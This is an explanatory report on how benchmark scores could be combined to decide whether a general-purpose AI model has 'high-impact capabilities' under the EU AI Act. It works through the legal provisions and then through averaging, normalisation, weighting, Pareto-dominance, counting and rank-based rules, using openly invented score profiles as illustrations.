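# Combining many benchmark scores into a legal finding that an AI model matches the frontier

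## What the AI Act asks, and what the test scores look like

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The company that places such a model on the EU market is its "provider".

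The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion. Providers that release a model as open source are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

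### The legal test

Under Article 3(64) of the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities "match or exceed" those recorded for the most advanced general-purpose models. The wording is the same in the 2024 original and in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to these capabilities. "Frontier parity" is shorthand for the finding that a model meets this definition. The definition contains no score or list of tasks. Because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, a model could meet it at release and fall short two years later without having changed.

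*Article 51* of the AI Act sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which must be evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), a model qualifies if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

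For designation the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the types of input and output
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools
- reach in the internal market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
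- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives no weights for its seven criteria. Its entry on input and output types mentions "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each modality (text, images and so on), but neither the annex nor Article 51 sets those thresholds.

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats computation as only one of the relevant approximations for capability. The legislators called the threshold "initial" and wanted benchmarks and indicators to supplement it. They also said that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

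Computation is a convenient measure because it is a single figure, and nobody has to decide how much of it counts as science and how much as programming. There are dozens of benchmarks, though, and a regulator that uses more than one must decide how to combine the scores.

The natural place for an answer is Article 51(3), which requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, when necessary, to amend the thresholds and "to supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission makes under a power in the parent law. It enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either body can extend by another three. The drafting of Article 51(3) is a little odd, since it refers to thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no number. The legislators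 left any threshold for the capability route to be written later.

### How a provider contests the presumption

Article 52 sets out the classification procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for the capability route, or after learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

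Paragraphs 33 to 42 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) describe how the Commission intends to judge such arguments. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Under paragraph 34, a provider may try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities even though its training passed 10^25 FLOP. The provider bears the burden of producing the evidence. Paragraph 35 describes this evidence as information on achieved or anticipated capabilities, including "actual or forecasted benchmark results". Forecasts can come from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. Providers may need them because notification may be due before training has finished, when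 there is no model to test. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and techniques, the expected tool use and the expected context length (how much text the model can take in at once).

Under paragraph 37, the Commission will ask whether the provider has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This high standard of proof works much better for a model that used a great deal of computation but is weak at everything than for one that is strong in some fields and middling in others.

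According to paragraph 38, the Commission expects the level that separates the most advanced models from the rest to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and it does not read Article 3(64) as referring to a fixed level. Under paragraph 39, it will assess whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", considering how far the training computation exceeds the threshold and anything else that bears on the model's capability, including benchmark scores.

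The guidelines contain no list of benchmarks, no weights and no rule for combining results. A provider that submits twelve results, with its model leading on three and trailing on nine, cannot tell from the guidelines whether it has made its case. Paragraph 36 requires the Commission to give reasons when it accepts or rejects the arguments, so the first decision on mixed results would reveal some of the Commission's method, at least to the provider that receives it. The heavier duties apply in the meantime, because filing arguments does not suspend them. Under paragraph 40, mitigations are not grounds for taking a model out of the class.

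Article 51(1)(a) has no minimum for computation, so a model that matched the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP would meet the condition as written. But in two footnotes to the guidelines, the Commission takes the view that, without a delegated act, only crossing the computation threshold or modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities with enough further computation can trigger the duty to notify. On a question-and-answer page about the guidelines, it also calls the whole capability route the "compute threshold condition". In practice, benchmark results can therefore matter in two situations. A provider above the threshold can use them to argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk, and the Commission can use them, alongside the other criteria in Annex XIII, to classify a model below the threshold that way.

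### The position in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other changes, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XIII, and its list of amendments skips from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6). It restated Article 97, which governs delegated acts, and kept the power under Article 51(3). That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

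No delegated act on benchmarks appears to exist. The European Commission's online text of Article 51, which follows the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, still has the original 10^25 figure, includes no added benchmarks, and lists only the 2025 guidelines as a further resource. Harmonised standards will not supply benchmarks soon either. European Parliament Research notes that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and such standards would in any case cover what providers must do rather than which models belong to the class.

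LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note from February, seen by the news service MLex, on the Commission's plans. The top priority was an implementing act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the priorities also included a review of the computation threshold. The Commission had "de-prioritised" systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice, though it was unclear whether this ruled out adoption in 2026. "Systemic-risk criteria" most likely means the Annex XIII list, which the Commission can amend under Article 52(4). If so, the Commission had chosen to review the computation threshold before the broader set of criteria.

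*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. If the threshold catches many models well behind the leaders, more providers have a reason to contest the presumption, and the need for a rule on benchmark results becomes more pressing.

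The consequences of classification can now be enforced. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, carries out this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

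### Score profiles and four choices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A model's score profile is its results on all the benchmarks considered. The reference model is the model whose results others must reach.

The table shows three invented score profiles on four real benchmarks. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, names all four as examples of tests of general capability. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and GPQA-diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. MATH-level-5 is the hardest tier of a collection of competition mathematics problems. HumanEval tests short programming tasks. All four date from 2024 or earlier, and the best current models have little room to improve on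 them, but they are simple enough to show the difficulty.

| Per cent correct (invented) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model R | 84 | 78 | 80 | 90 |
| Model A | 80 | 74 | 96 | 94 |
| Model B | 83 | 77 | 79 | 89 |

Model A is excellent at mathematics, good at programming, and somewhat behind R in general knowledge and science. Model B is one point behind R on everything. To decide whether either matches the frontier, a regulator has to choose which benchmarks count, what common scale to put them on, what rule combines them, and where to set the threshold. With these three rows, changing any one of the four choices is enough to change a verdict.

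Which model ranks higher depends on the selection of benchmarks. Over all four, A averages 86 and R averages 83, so A is ahead. Without the mathematics test, A averages 82.7 and R averages 84, so R is ahead. The word "generality" in Recital 111 suggests that the set should be broad, but a regulator could defend many broad sets.

All four columns are percentages, but they are not on a common scale, because a percentage point does not represent the same achievement on every benchmark. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% on GPQA-diamond, where each question has four options, and almost 0% on HumanEval. A familiar remedy is to rescale each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. R then averages 0.56 and A averages 0.50. This reverses their order without removing any benchmark, because R's four-point lead on MMLU-Pro now counts for slightly more than A's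 sixteen-point lead in mathematics.

Averaging is only one possible rule. A regulator could require a model to equal R on every benchmark, in which case A and B both fail. It could also require parity on at least two of the four, which A achieves, or on at least three, which A does not. Which rule best fits the words "match or exceed" is a question of legal interpretation that the Commission has not answered in the guidelines.

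The result also depends on where the regulator draws the line. One point on GPQA-diamond is about two questions, and a score near 78% has a sampling error of roughly three points, so B's deficit there could easily be chance. If the regulator allows a tolerance of two points, B matches R on every benchmark, while A, with its higher average, still falls short on two. The regulator must also decide whose scores set the line. Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural, which could mean the best score any of them has recorded on each benchmark. In the table, that puts the line at 84, 78, 96 and 94. No model in the table reaches it on all four benchmarks, and none reaches its average of 88. Even R would fail, although the most advanced models should pass this test by definition.

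## Averages and composite indices: what the mathematics settles and what it leaves open

Averaging is the simplest way to turn a score profile into one number. Suppose a model scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ on n benchmarks, and the regulator gives the benchmarks positive weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Then

- weighted arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- weighted geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

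For two equally weighted benchmark scores of 40 and 90, the arithmetic mean is 65 and the geometric mean is 60 (the square root of 40 × 90). Both are compensatory rules, meaning that a high score on one benchmark can make up for a low score on another, but the geometric mean penalizes uneven scores.

A composite index combines a mean of this kind with the decisions made before and after taking it. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. The handbook is about ranking countries, but the same statistics apply to models. Of its ten steps, a frontier finding depends most on selecting the tests, normalising the scores, weighting them and combining them. The finding then also requires a cut-off, which a country ranking does not need.

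The OECD wants the selection to start from a definition of what is being measured, not from the available data. That is hard to follow here because the Act's definition lists no abilities. The selection also affects the weighting. If a regulator picks five mathematics tests and one science test and weights all six equally, mathematics gets five sixths of the total weight.

### Choosing a scale is choosing weights

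Three normalisation methods are common:

- Min-max scaling, the 0-to-1 rescaling from the previous section, subtracts the lowest score on a benchmark and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest.
- Standardising subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.
- Distance to a reference divides each score by the reference model's score.

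The next table applies them, with equal weights, to the three invented score profiles from the previous section. Model A is 4 points behind the reference model R on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, 16 ahead on MATH-level-5 and 4 ahead on HumanEval. Model B is just behind R on all four.

| Scaling (invented scores) | R | A | B | Value of one MMLU-Pro point, in MATH-level-5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
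| None | 83 | 86 | 82 | 1 |
| Distance to R | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Standardised | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 4.6 |
| Min-max | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 4.25 |

A beats R in the first two rows and loses in the last two. The last column shows why. Each method subtracts a constant from the scores on a benchmark and divides by another, b. When the regulator compares two models by their arithmetic means, the subtracted constants cancel, and A's lead over R is the sum over all benchmarks of w × (A's score − R's score) ÷ b. Dividing a benchmark's scores by b therefore has the same effect as dividing its weight by b. Under min-max scaling, R's small lead in general knowledge outweighs A's large lead in mathematics only because these three models happen to score close together in general knowledge and far apart in mathematics.

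Min-max scaling and standardising therefore depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose we add an old model C, also invented, that scores 40, 30, 20 and 50. Under min-max scaling A now gets 0.96 and R gets 0.92, so A leads again, although neither model's own scores have changed. Standardising produces the same reversal. A regulator that used either method would have to fix the pool by rule, or providers would have a reason to argue about which outdated models belong in it.

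Distance to a reference avoids this problem and seems to suit a test of whether a model "matches" others, since the pass mark is 1. But the result depends on where each scale puts zero. The OECD gives an example with two countries, scored on temperature and humidity relative to the leader. Between 2003 and 2004, one country's index rises very slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls if they are in Fahrenheit. The same problem can arise with benchmarks. Say R scores 50 on a four-option multiple-choice test and 50 on a programming test, and another model scores 40 and 61. The ratios are 0.80 and 1.22, which average 1.01, so the model passes. The regulator could just as reasonably count from the 25% that guessing would earn on the multiple-choice test. The first ratio would then drop to 15/25, or 0.60, and the average to 0.91, so the model would fail.

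### What a weight means

In an arithmetic mean, the ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange between the indicators, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) show in *Ratings and rankings*. If MMLU-Pro has a weight of 0.4 and HumanEval 0.2, a model that loses one point on MMLU-Pro must gain two on HumanEval to keep the same composite score. People usually read weights as statements of importance instead, and a common way to set them is to have each expert divide 100 points among the indicators, giving more points to those that matter more.

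Benchmarks with equal weights can have unequal influence on the final ranking, because influence also depends on how widely each benchmark's scores spread and how they correlate with the others. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. They measure influence by the squared correlation between each item and the overall score. If publications vary much more than the other two (a variance of 7 against 1), their influence is 0.78 and that of the others 0.016 each. Standardising the items gives them equal variance, but if teaching and administration then correlate at 0.7, each has an influence of 0.66 and publications only 0.23. In the same way, two overlapping programming tests would reduce the influence of a science test.

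Real indices have the same problem. In the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index, the weights of the four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%. For each indicator, Paruolo and colleagues estimated how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. The estimates were all between 78% and 84%. The indicators were so strongly correlated that the researchers called the weights "little more than cosmetic". They also tried to calculate the weights that would give each indicator the importance the developers had declared. For four of the five indices they tried, some weights would have had to be negative, which in a test of AI models would mean lowering a model's overall score for doing better on a benchmark. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method that makes each indicator's share of the variance equal its intended weight, though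 a high score on one indicator can still offset a low score on another.

Benchmark scores also tend to correlate across models, a pattern covered in the section on latent-ability models. The choice of weights therefore matters little when ranking a large field that runs from very weak to very strong. But the legal question concerns a single model near the top, where a small shift in weights can change the finding.

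### When the weights decide the verdict

The condition is short enough to derive in full. Let d₁, …, dₙ be the candidate's score on each benchmark minus the reference model's. The candidate's weighted arithmetic mean is at least as high as the reference model's exactly when

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ ≥ 0.

Whatever the weights, the candidate passes if every difference is zero or positive and fails if every difference is negative, as for model B.

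Whenever the candidate is ahead on one benchmark j and behind on another benchmark k, the scores alone don't determine whether it passes, because the result also depends on the weights. If j gets almost all the weight and every other benchmark gets a tiny positive weight, the weighted sum is close to dⱼ, which is positive, so the candidate passes. If k gets almost all the weight instead, the sum is close to dₖ, which is negative, so the candidate fails.

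Rescaling the scores does not stop the result from depending on the weights, because dividing a difference by a positive number does not change its sign. Using the geometric mean does not help either, because the candidate then passes when the weighted sum of the logarithms of its score ratios is at least zero, and each logarithm has the same sign as the corresponding difference. A tolerance reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the regulator accepts a shortfall of t points in the average, the weights still matter whenever the candidate's worst difference is below −t and its best is above −t.

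This does not make the verdict a coin toss. For model A the differences are −4, −4, +16 and +4, and since the weights add up to 1, the condition reduces to

5 × (weight of mathematics) + 2 × (weight of programming) ≥ 1.

Equal weights give 1.75, a comfortable pass. Weights of 45% each for general knowledge and science and 5% each for mathematics and programming give 0.35, a clear fail. But if the regulator commits only to keeping every weight between 15% and 35%, the lowest possible value is 1.05, so A passes under every permitted weighting. A rule can therefore give a definite answer on a mixed profile without agreement on exact weights, provided the limits are set before the scores come in. The section on re-scoring experiments covers how often real models have profiles like A's.

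### How far a strength may offset a weakness

Even with agreed weights and scales, a regulator has to decide how far high scores on some benchmarks can make up for low scores on others. The OECD compares two countries with scores of 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. AI developers have begun to build benchmarks on the same reasoning. *VAHBench* (2026), a test of systems that make long videos, combines three measures of quality by a geometric mean. Scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05 give a result of 0.335, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.6.

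These two means belong to a family that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies to scores for AI abilities. Each member of the family raises every score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the pth root. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the model's single worst score, and high scores elsewhere can no longer compensate for it. The paper argues for low values of p on the ground that general intelligence consists in having no critical weakness rather than in excelling at a few abilities. Someone who reads "match or exceed" as a comparison of overall level could reject that premise, and mathematics cannot settle the disagreement.

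Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean often changes less than the OECD handbook's example suggests. With equal weights and no rescaling, model A beats R under every power mean from p = 1 (arithmetic) through p = 0 (geometric) down to about p = −7. All of A's and R's scores are between 74 and 96, and the arithmetic and geometric means are nearly equal over such a narrow range. The choice matters when some scores are close to zero. The OECD's example is an index of technological achievement for 23 countries. South Korea, whose figures for royalties and the internet were a small fraction of Finland's, ranks 5th under the arithmetic mean and 16th under the geometric mean.

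### Whether the case for the geometric mean carries over

Work on measuring computer speed also supports the geometric mean. In 1986 Fleming and Wallace recommended it for results normalised to one of the machines being compared. Figures from Smith's 1988 reply, *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, illustrate the problem with the arithmetic mean. Computer 1 runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and Computer 2 runs them in 10 and 100. With Computer 1 as the base, Computer 2's relative times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. With Computer 2 as the base, Computer 1's relative times have the same average, so each machine appears about five times slower than the other. The geometric mean is 1 with either base, so the choice of base doesn't affect the comparison.

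Smith accepted that the geometric mean was consistent, but called it "consistently wrong". It gives Computers 1 and 2 the same score, although Computer 2 finishes both programs in 110 seconds and Computer 1 takes 1,001. In an example he took from Fleming and Wallace's article, one processor is the slowest of three by weighted average time and the fastest by geometric mean. He advised adding up the times first and normalising afterwards. *Weighted Geometric Mean Selected for SPECviewperf® Composite Numbers* (Licea-Kane) reports that an industry benchmarking group adopted a weighted geometric mean for its graphics tests in May 1995. The dispute was still going on in 2005, when Mashey wrote of a "war of means" in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*.

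Smith could call an index wrong by comparing it with total running time, a fact outside the index. Accuracy scores have no obvious equivalent. The closest is the number of tasks a model would complete out of a known mix of work, which is given by the arithmetic mean of its scores, weighted by each kind of task's share of the mix. A regulator that specified the mix would have a good argument for the arithmetic mean, but the AI Act does not specify a mix.

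Fleming and Wallace's side of the argument transfers even less well, because it relies on ratios. A machine can always become twice as fast, and "twice as fast" means the same at any speed. Accuracy stops at 100%, so a model at 60% cannot double its score. A bounded score can also be reported as an error rate, and the geometric mean can rank two models differently after that change. Suppose a candidate scores 99% and 60% on two benchmarks, and a reference model scores 90% and 70% (invented figures). The geometric means of their accuracies are 77.1 and 79.4, so the candidate loses. The geometric means of their error rates are 6.3 and 17.3, and since fewer errors are better, the candidate wins easily. The arithmetic mean puts the candidate half a point behind in both cases.

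The geometric mean also treats a model that knows nothing very differently from one test to another. On a four-option test, guessing still earns points, so the mean falls only a little. On a programming test the model scores 0, which makes the whole product zero. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) points out that min-max scaling produces such zeros by design. In the table above, A and B would each have two of them, for scores as high as 80 and 89. The usual fix is to replace zeros with a small positive number, which *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), an index of how economically organisations use AI models, sets at one billionth. The size of that number is another hidden choice. With four equally weighted benchmarks, a model with three perfect scores and one zero gets about 0.006 if the zero is replaced with one billionth, and 0.32 if it is replaced with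 one hundredth.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) sensibly combines energy use by a geometric mean, so that benchmarks with long answers do not dominate the total, and accuracy by an arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is also the better choice for a frontier finding based on accuracy. A regulator worried about hidden weaknesses would do better to add a minimum score on each benchmark than to rely on the geometric mean to detect them.

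### What the handbook asks of an index builder

The OECD treats every set of weights as a value judgement, even when the weights come from a statistical method such as principal component analysis. Those weights correct for overlap between indicators and do not measure their importance. Equal weights are a value judgement too, and can hide the lack of a reason for choosing them. Two highly correlated indicators may count the same thing twice, but the OECD warns against reducing their weight because of the correlation alone, since they may still measure different things. Builders should discuss openly whether to let indicators offset one another. If the weights are meant to express importance, both the OECD and Paruolo and colleagues point to rules that do not allow such offsetting, which the next section covers.

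The most useful thing to demand is a sensitivity analysis. The OECD recommends varying the doubtful choices together, thousands of times if necessary, including which indicators to use, how to scale and weight them, and which type of mean to take. The builder then publishes the range of ranks that each country receives. For a legal finding, the range of verdicts matters more, because verdicts can change even when the rankings stay similar. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, includes a test with drastically different weights. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.957, where 1 means identical, yet ten jurisdictions moved to a different tier, which the correlation alone would not show.

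If every possible set of weights is equally likely, model A matches R in 77% of cases. If each weight must be between 15% and 35%, A matches R in all cases. The percentage therefore depends on which weightings the regulator will consider, and the handbook leaves that decision to the people building the index.

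## Dominance, counting and ranking rules: what the theorems allow

A candidate passes under every possible set of weights only if it scores at least as high as the reference model on every benchmark. A regulator could adopt that condition as the rule and avoid arguments about weights. It could also count the benchmarks on which the candidate matches or beats the reference model, or rank the models on each benchmark and combine the ranks. None of these rules takes into account how far one model leads another on a benchmark.

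### Pareto dominance

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition that one option Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. Weak dominance drops the second condition, so two identical score profiles weakly dominate each other.

Dominance needs no weights because it never lets a high score on one benchmark make up for a low score on another. It also needs no common scale, since a regulator can report GPQA-diamond as a percentage, as points above chance or on a logarithmic scale without changing which model scores higher.

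In the invented profiles, the reference model R is one point ahead of Model B on every benchmark, so R dominates B. Model A trails R on two benchmarks and leads on two, so neither dominates the other, and A and R are incomparable.

If model X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on profiling language models for particular applications, uses this to prove that every finite group of models has at least one undominated member. A frontier of undominated models therefore always exists, whereas there may be no model that matches the best score on every benchmark. The paper also limits comparisons to scores measured in the same way, so dominance is meaningless if one developer tests with tools and another without.

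### How often dominance gives no answer

Suppose a candidate and R are equally good, so that each has an even chance of scoring higher on any benchmark, and the benchmarks are independent. The candidate then leads on all n benchmarks with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 16 for four benchmarks and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Either model could be ahead, so the chance that one dominates the other is twice that, or 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, as Allmendinger and colleagues derive. On ten benchmarks, one of two equally good models would dominate the other about once in 500 comparisons.

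A candidate that is better than R may still fail to beat it on every benchmark. If it has a 90% chance of beating R on each of ten independent benchmarks, it has about a 35% chance of beating R on all ten.

Real benchmark scores correlate, which makes dominance more common. If the gaps between the two equally good models are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two benchmarks, the candidate has a 1/(n + 1) chance of leading on all n benchmarks. For ten benchmarks that is 9%, compared with 0.1% if the gaps were independent.

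The undominated set also tends to grow with the number of benchmarks. Allmendinger and colleagues counted undominated options in randomly generated optimisation problems with 2 to 20 criteria. Fewer than 5% of the options were undominated with two criteria, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20. Their criteria were nearly independent, so the shares for language models would be lower, but they would still rise as benchmarks were added. A model that leads a rival on one benchmark keeps that lead when the regulator adds others. A new benchmark can therefore add models to the undominated set, but it cannot remove one unless that model tied with another on every existing benchmark.

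### Three tests that are easy to confuse

A regulator could build several tests out of dominance, and they disagree about mixed profiles.

| Test | What the candidate needs | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches R everywhere | At least R's score on every benchmark | Fails | Fails |
| Not dominated by R | A lead over R on at least one benchmark, or a tie on all | Passes | Fails |
| Undominated in the pool | The same against every other model | Passes | Fails |

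The last two tests give the same result here only because the pool is so small. If we add a Model D that scores one point higher than A on every benchmark, D dominates A, so A is no longer undominated, but R still doesn't dominate A.

Requiring a model to match R on every benchmark is so strict that R itself would usually fail on a second run. If each repeat score is equally likely to land above or below the original, R has only a 1 in 16 chance of equaling or beating all four of its old scores. Requiring only that R not dominate the model is very lenient. A narrow mathematics model that beat R by one point on MATH-level-5 and scored 0 on everything else would pass. A provider that shows only that its model falls short of R on some benchmark has therefore shown much less than one that shows R dominates its model.

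A tolerance makes it more reasonable to require a match on every benchmark, but *Beyond Leaderboards* warns that approximate ties need not be transitive. With a tolerance of two points, a score of 82.5 matches 84, and 81 matches 82.5, but 81 does not match 84. If every newly classified model could serve as the reference for the next one, the standard could drift downwards without anyone deciding to lower it. A tolerance in points also brings back the problem of scale, though setting it from each benchmark's sampling error would help.

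*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) looks for the undominated models in arenas where models compete in pairs. It measures how firmly one model dominates another by the dominant model's smallest lead on any criterion. R's smallest lead over B is one point, which a rerun could easily erase.

### Counting rules

A counting rule requires a model to reach a set level on at least k of n benchmarks. With k = n and R's scores as the levels, the rule is the same as the test of matching R on every benchmark. With k = 1, reaching the level on any one benchmark is enough. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also contains a per-benchmark comparison, but it serves a different purpose, which the section on other rules describes.

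The effect of k depends on n. The next table gives the chance that a candidate exactly as good as R passes, assuming each benchmark is an independent coin toss.

| Benchmarks the candidate must match | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 0.4% | 0.0001% |
| Three quarters | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Half | 69% | 64% | 59% |
| Three, whatever n is | 31% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Any one | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

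A rule requiring wins on three benchmarks is demanding in a set of four and very easy to meet in a set of 20. If officials retire old benchmarks without replacing them, the same k becomes harder to meet. Requiring a share of wins doesn't fully solve this. An equal model should win about half the benchmarks, and luck averages out as n grows, so a share of three quarters becomes harder for it to reach. Correlation between the gaps reduces these effects. If the gaps correlate at 0.5, as above, an equal model is equally likely to win any number of benchmarks from 0 to n, and its chance of winning at least 15 out of 20 is 29%, compared with 2% if the gaps are independent.

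Counting rules have implicit weights too. Each benchmark counts once, so the choice of benchmarks sets the weights, as it does in an equally weighted average. Counting rules also treat a one-point shortfall the same as a 30-point shortfall.

May's theorem, from social choice theory (the study of how to combine votes), provides a mathematical argument for setting k at half. The theorem concerns a choice between two options. Applied to benchmarks, it shows that majority rule is the only method that relies solely on which model leads on each benchmark, treats all benchmarks alike, treats both models alike and lets one extra win break a tie. A three-quarters rule treats the models unequally because it requires more of the candidate than of R. A regulator may have good reasons for that, but they concern who should bear the risk of a mistake, not capability.

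### Ranks, win rates and Borda counts

Rank-based rules compare each model with all the others in a pool. Three are common:

- Mean rank orders the models on each benchmark, with 1 for the best, and averages each model's positions.
- Win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over all benchmarks.
- The Borda count, after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, gives the best of m models m − 1 points on each benchmark, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0, and adds up the points.

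Without ties, the three always produce the same order. HELM, a Stanford University suite of language-model tests, has used win rates. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical representations, uses the Borda count.

Like min-max scaling, these rules depend on the pool. Suppose the regulator adds a fifth test to the invented profiles:

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Fifth test | Borda points without B | Borda points with B |
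|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 84 | 78 | 80 | 90 | 55 | 2 | 7 |
| A | 80 | 74 | 96 | 94 | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 83 | 77 | 79 | 89 | 54 | – | 2 |

A is ahead of R when they are the only two models in the pool, but falls behind once B joins, even though A's and R's scores haven't changed. B falls between them on the two benchmarks where R leads, which doubles R's advantage there. B comes last on the other three, which leaves A's advantage unchanged. B could well be a smaller version of R from the same developer.

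Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe how a researcher can widen a new algorithm's lead over a rival by entering several weaker variants of it. They also show that whether the difference between two algorithms counts as statistically significant can depend on which other algorithms are included. They compared two classification algorithms by mean rank on 54 datasets, ranking them alongside two others. The difference was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of others.

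Rankings of language models show the same instability. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 models on world history questions by accuracy, speed and length of output, and averaged the ranks. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of 57 subjects.

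Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two algorithms with tests that use only those two algorithms' results, such as the sign test, which counts wins. A regulator could use the sign test to choose k. If the benchmarks are independent, a model exactly as good as R would lose on at least nine of twelve 7% of the time, so nine losses would not meet the usual 5% standard of evidence. Ten losses would meet it, at 2%. With only four benchmarks, even four losses would not, because an equal model has a 6% chance of losing on all of them.

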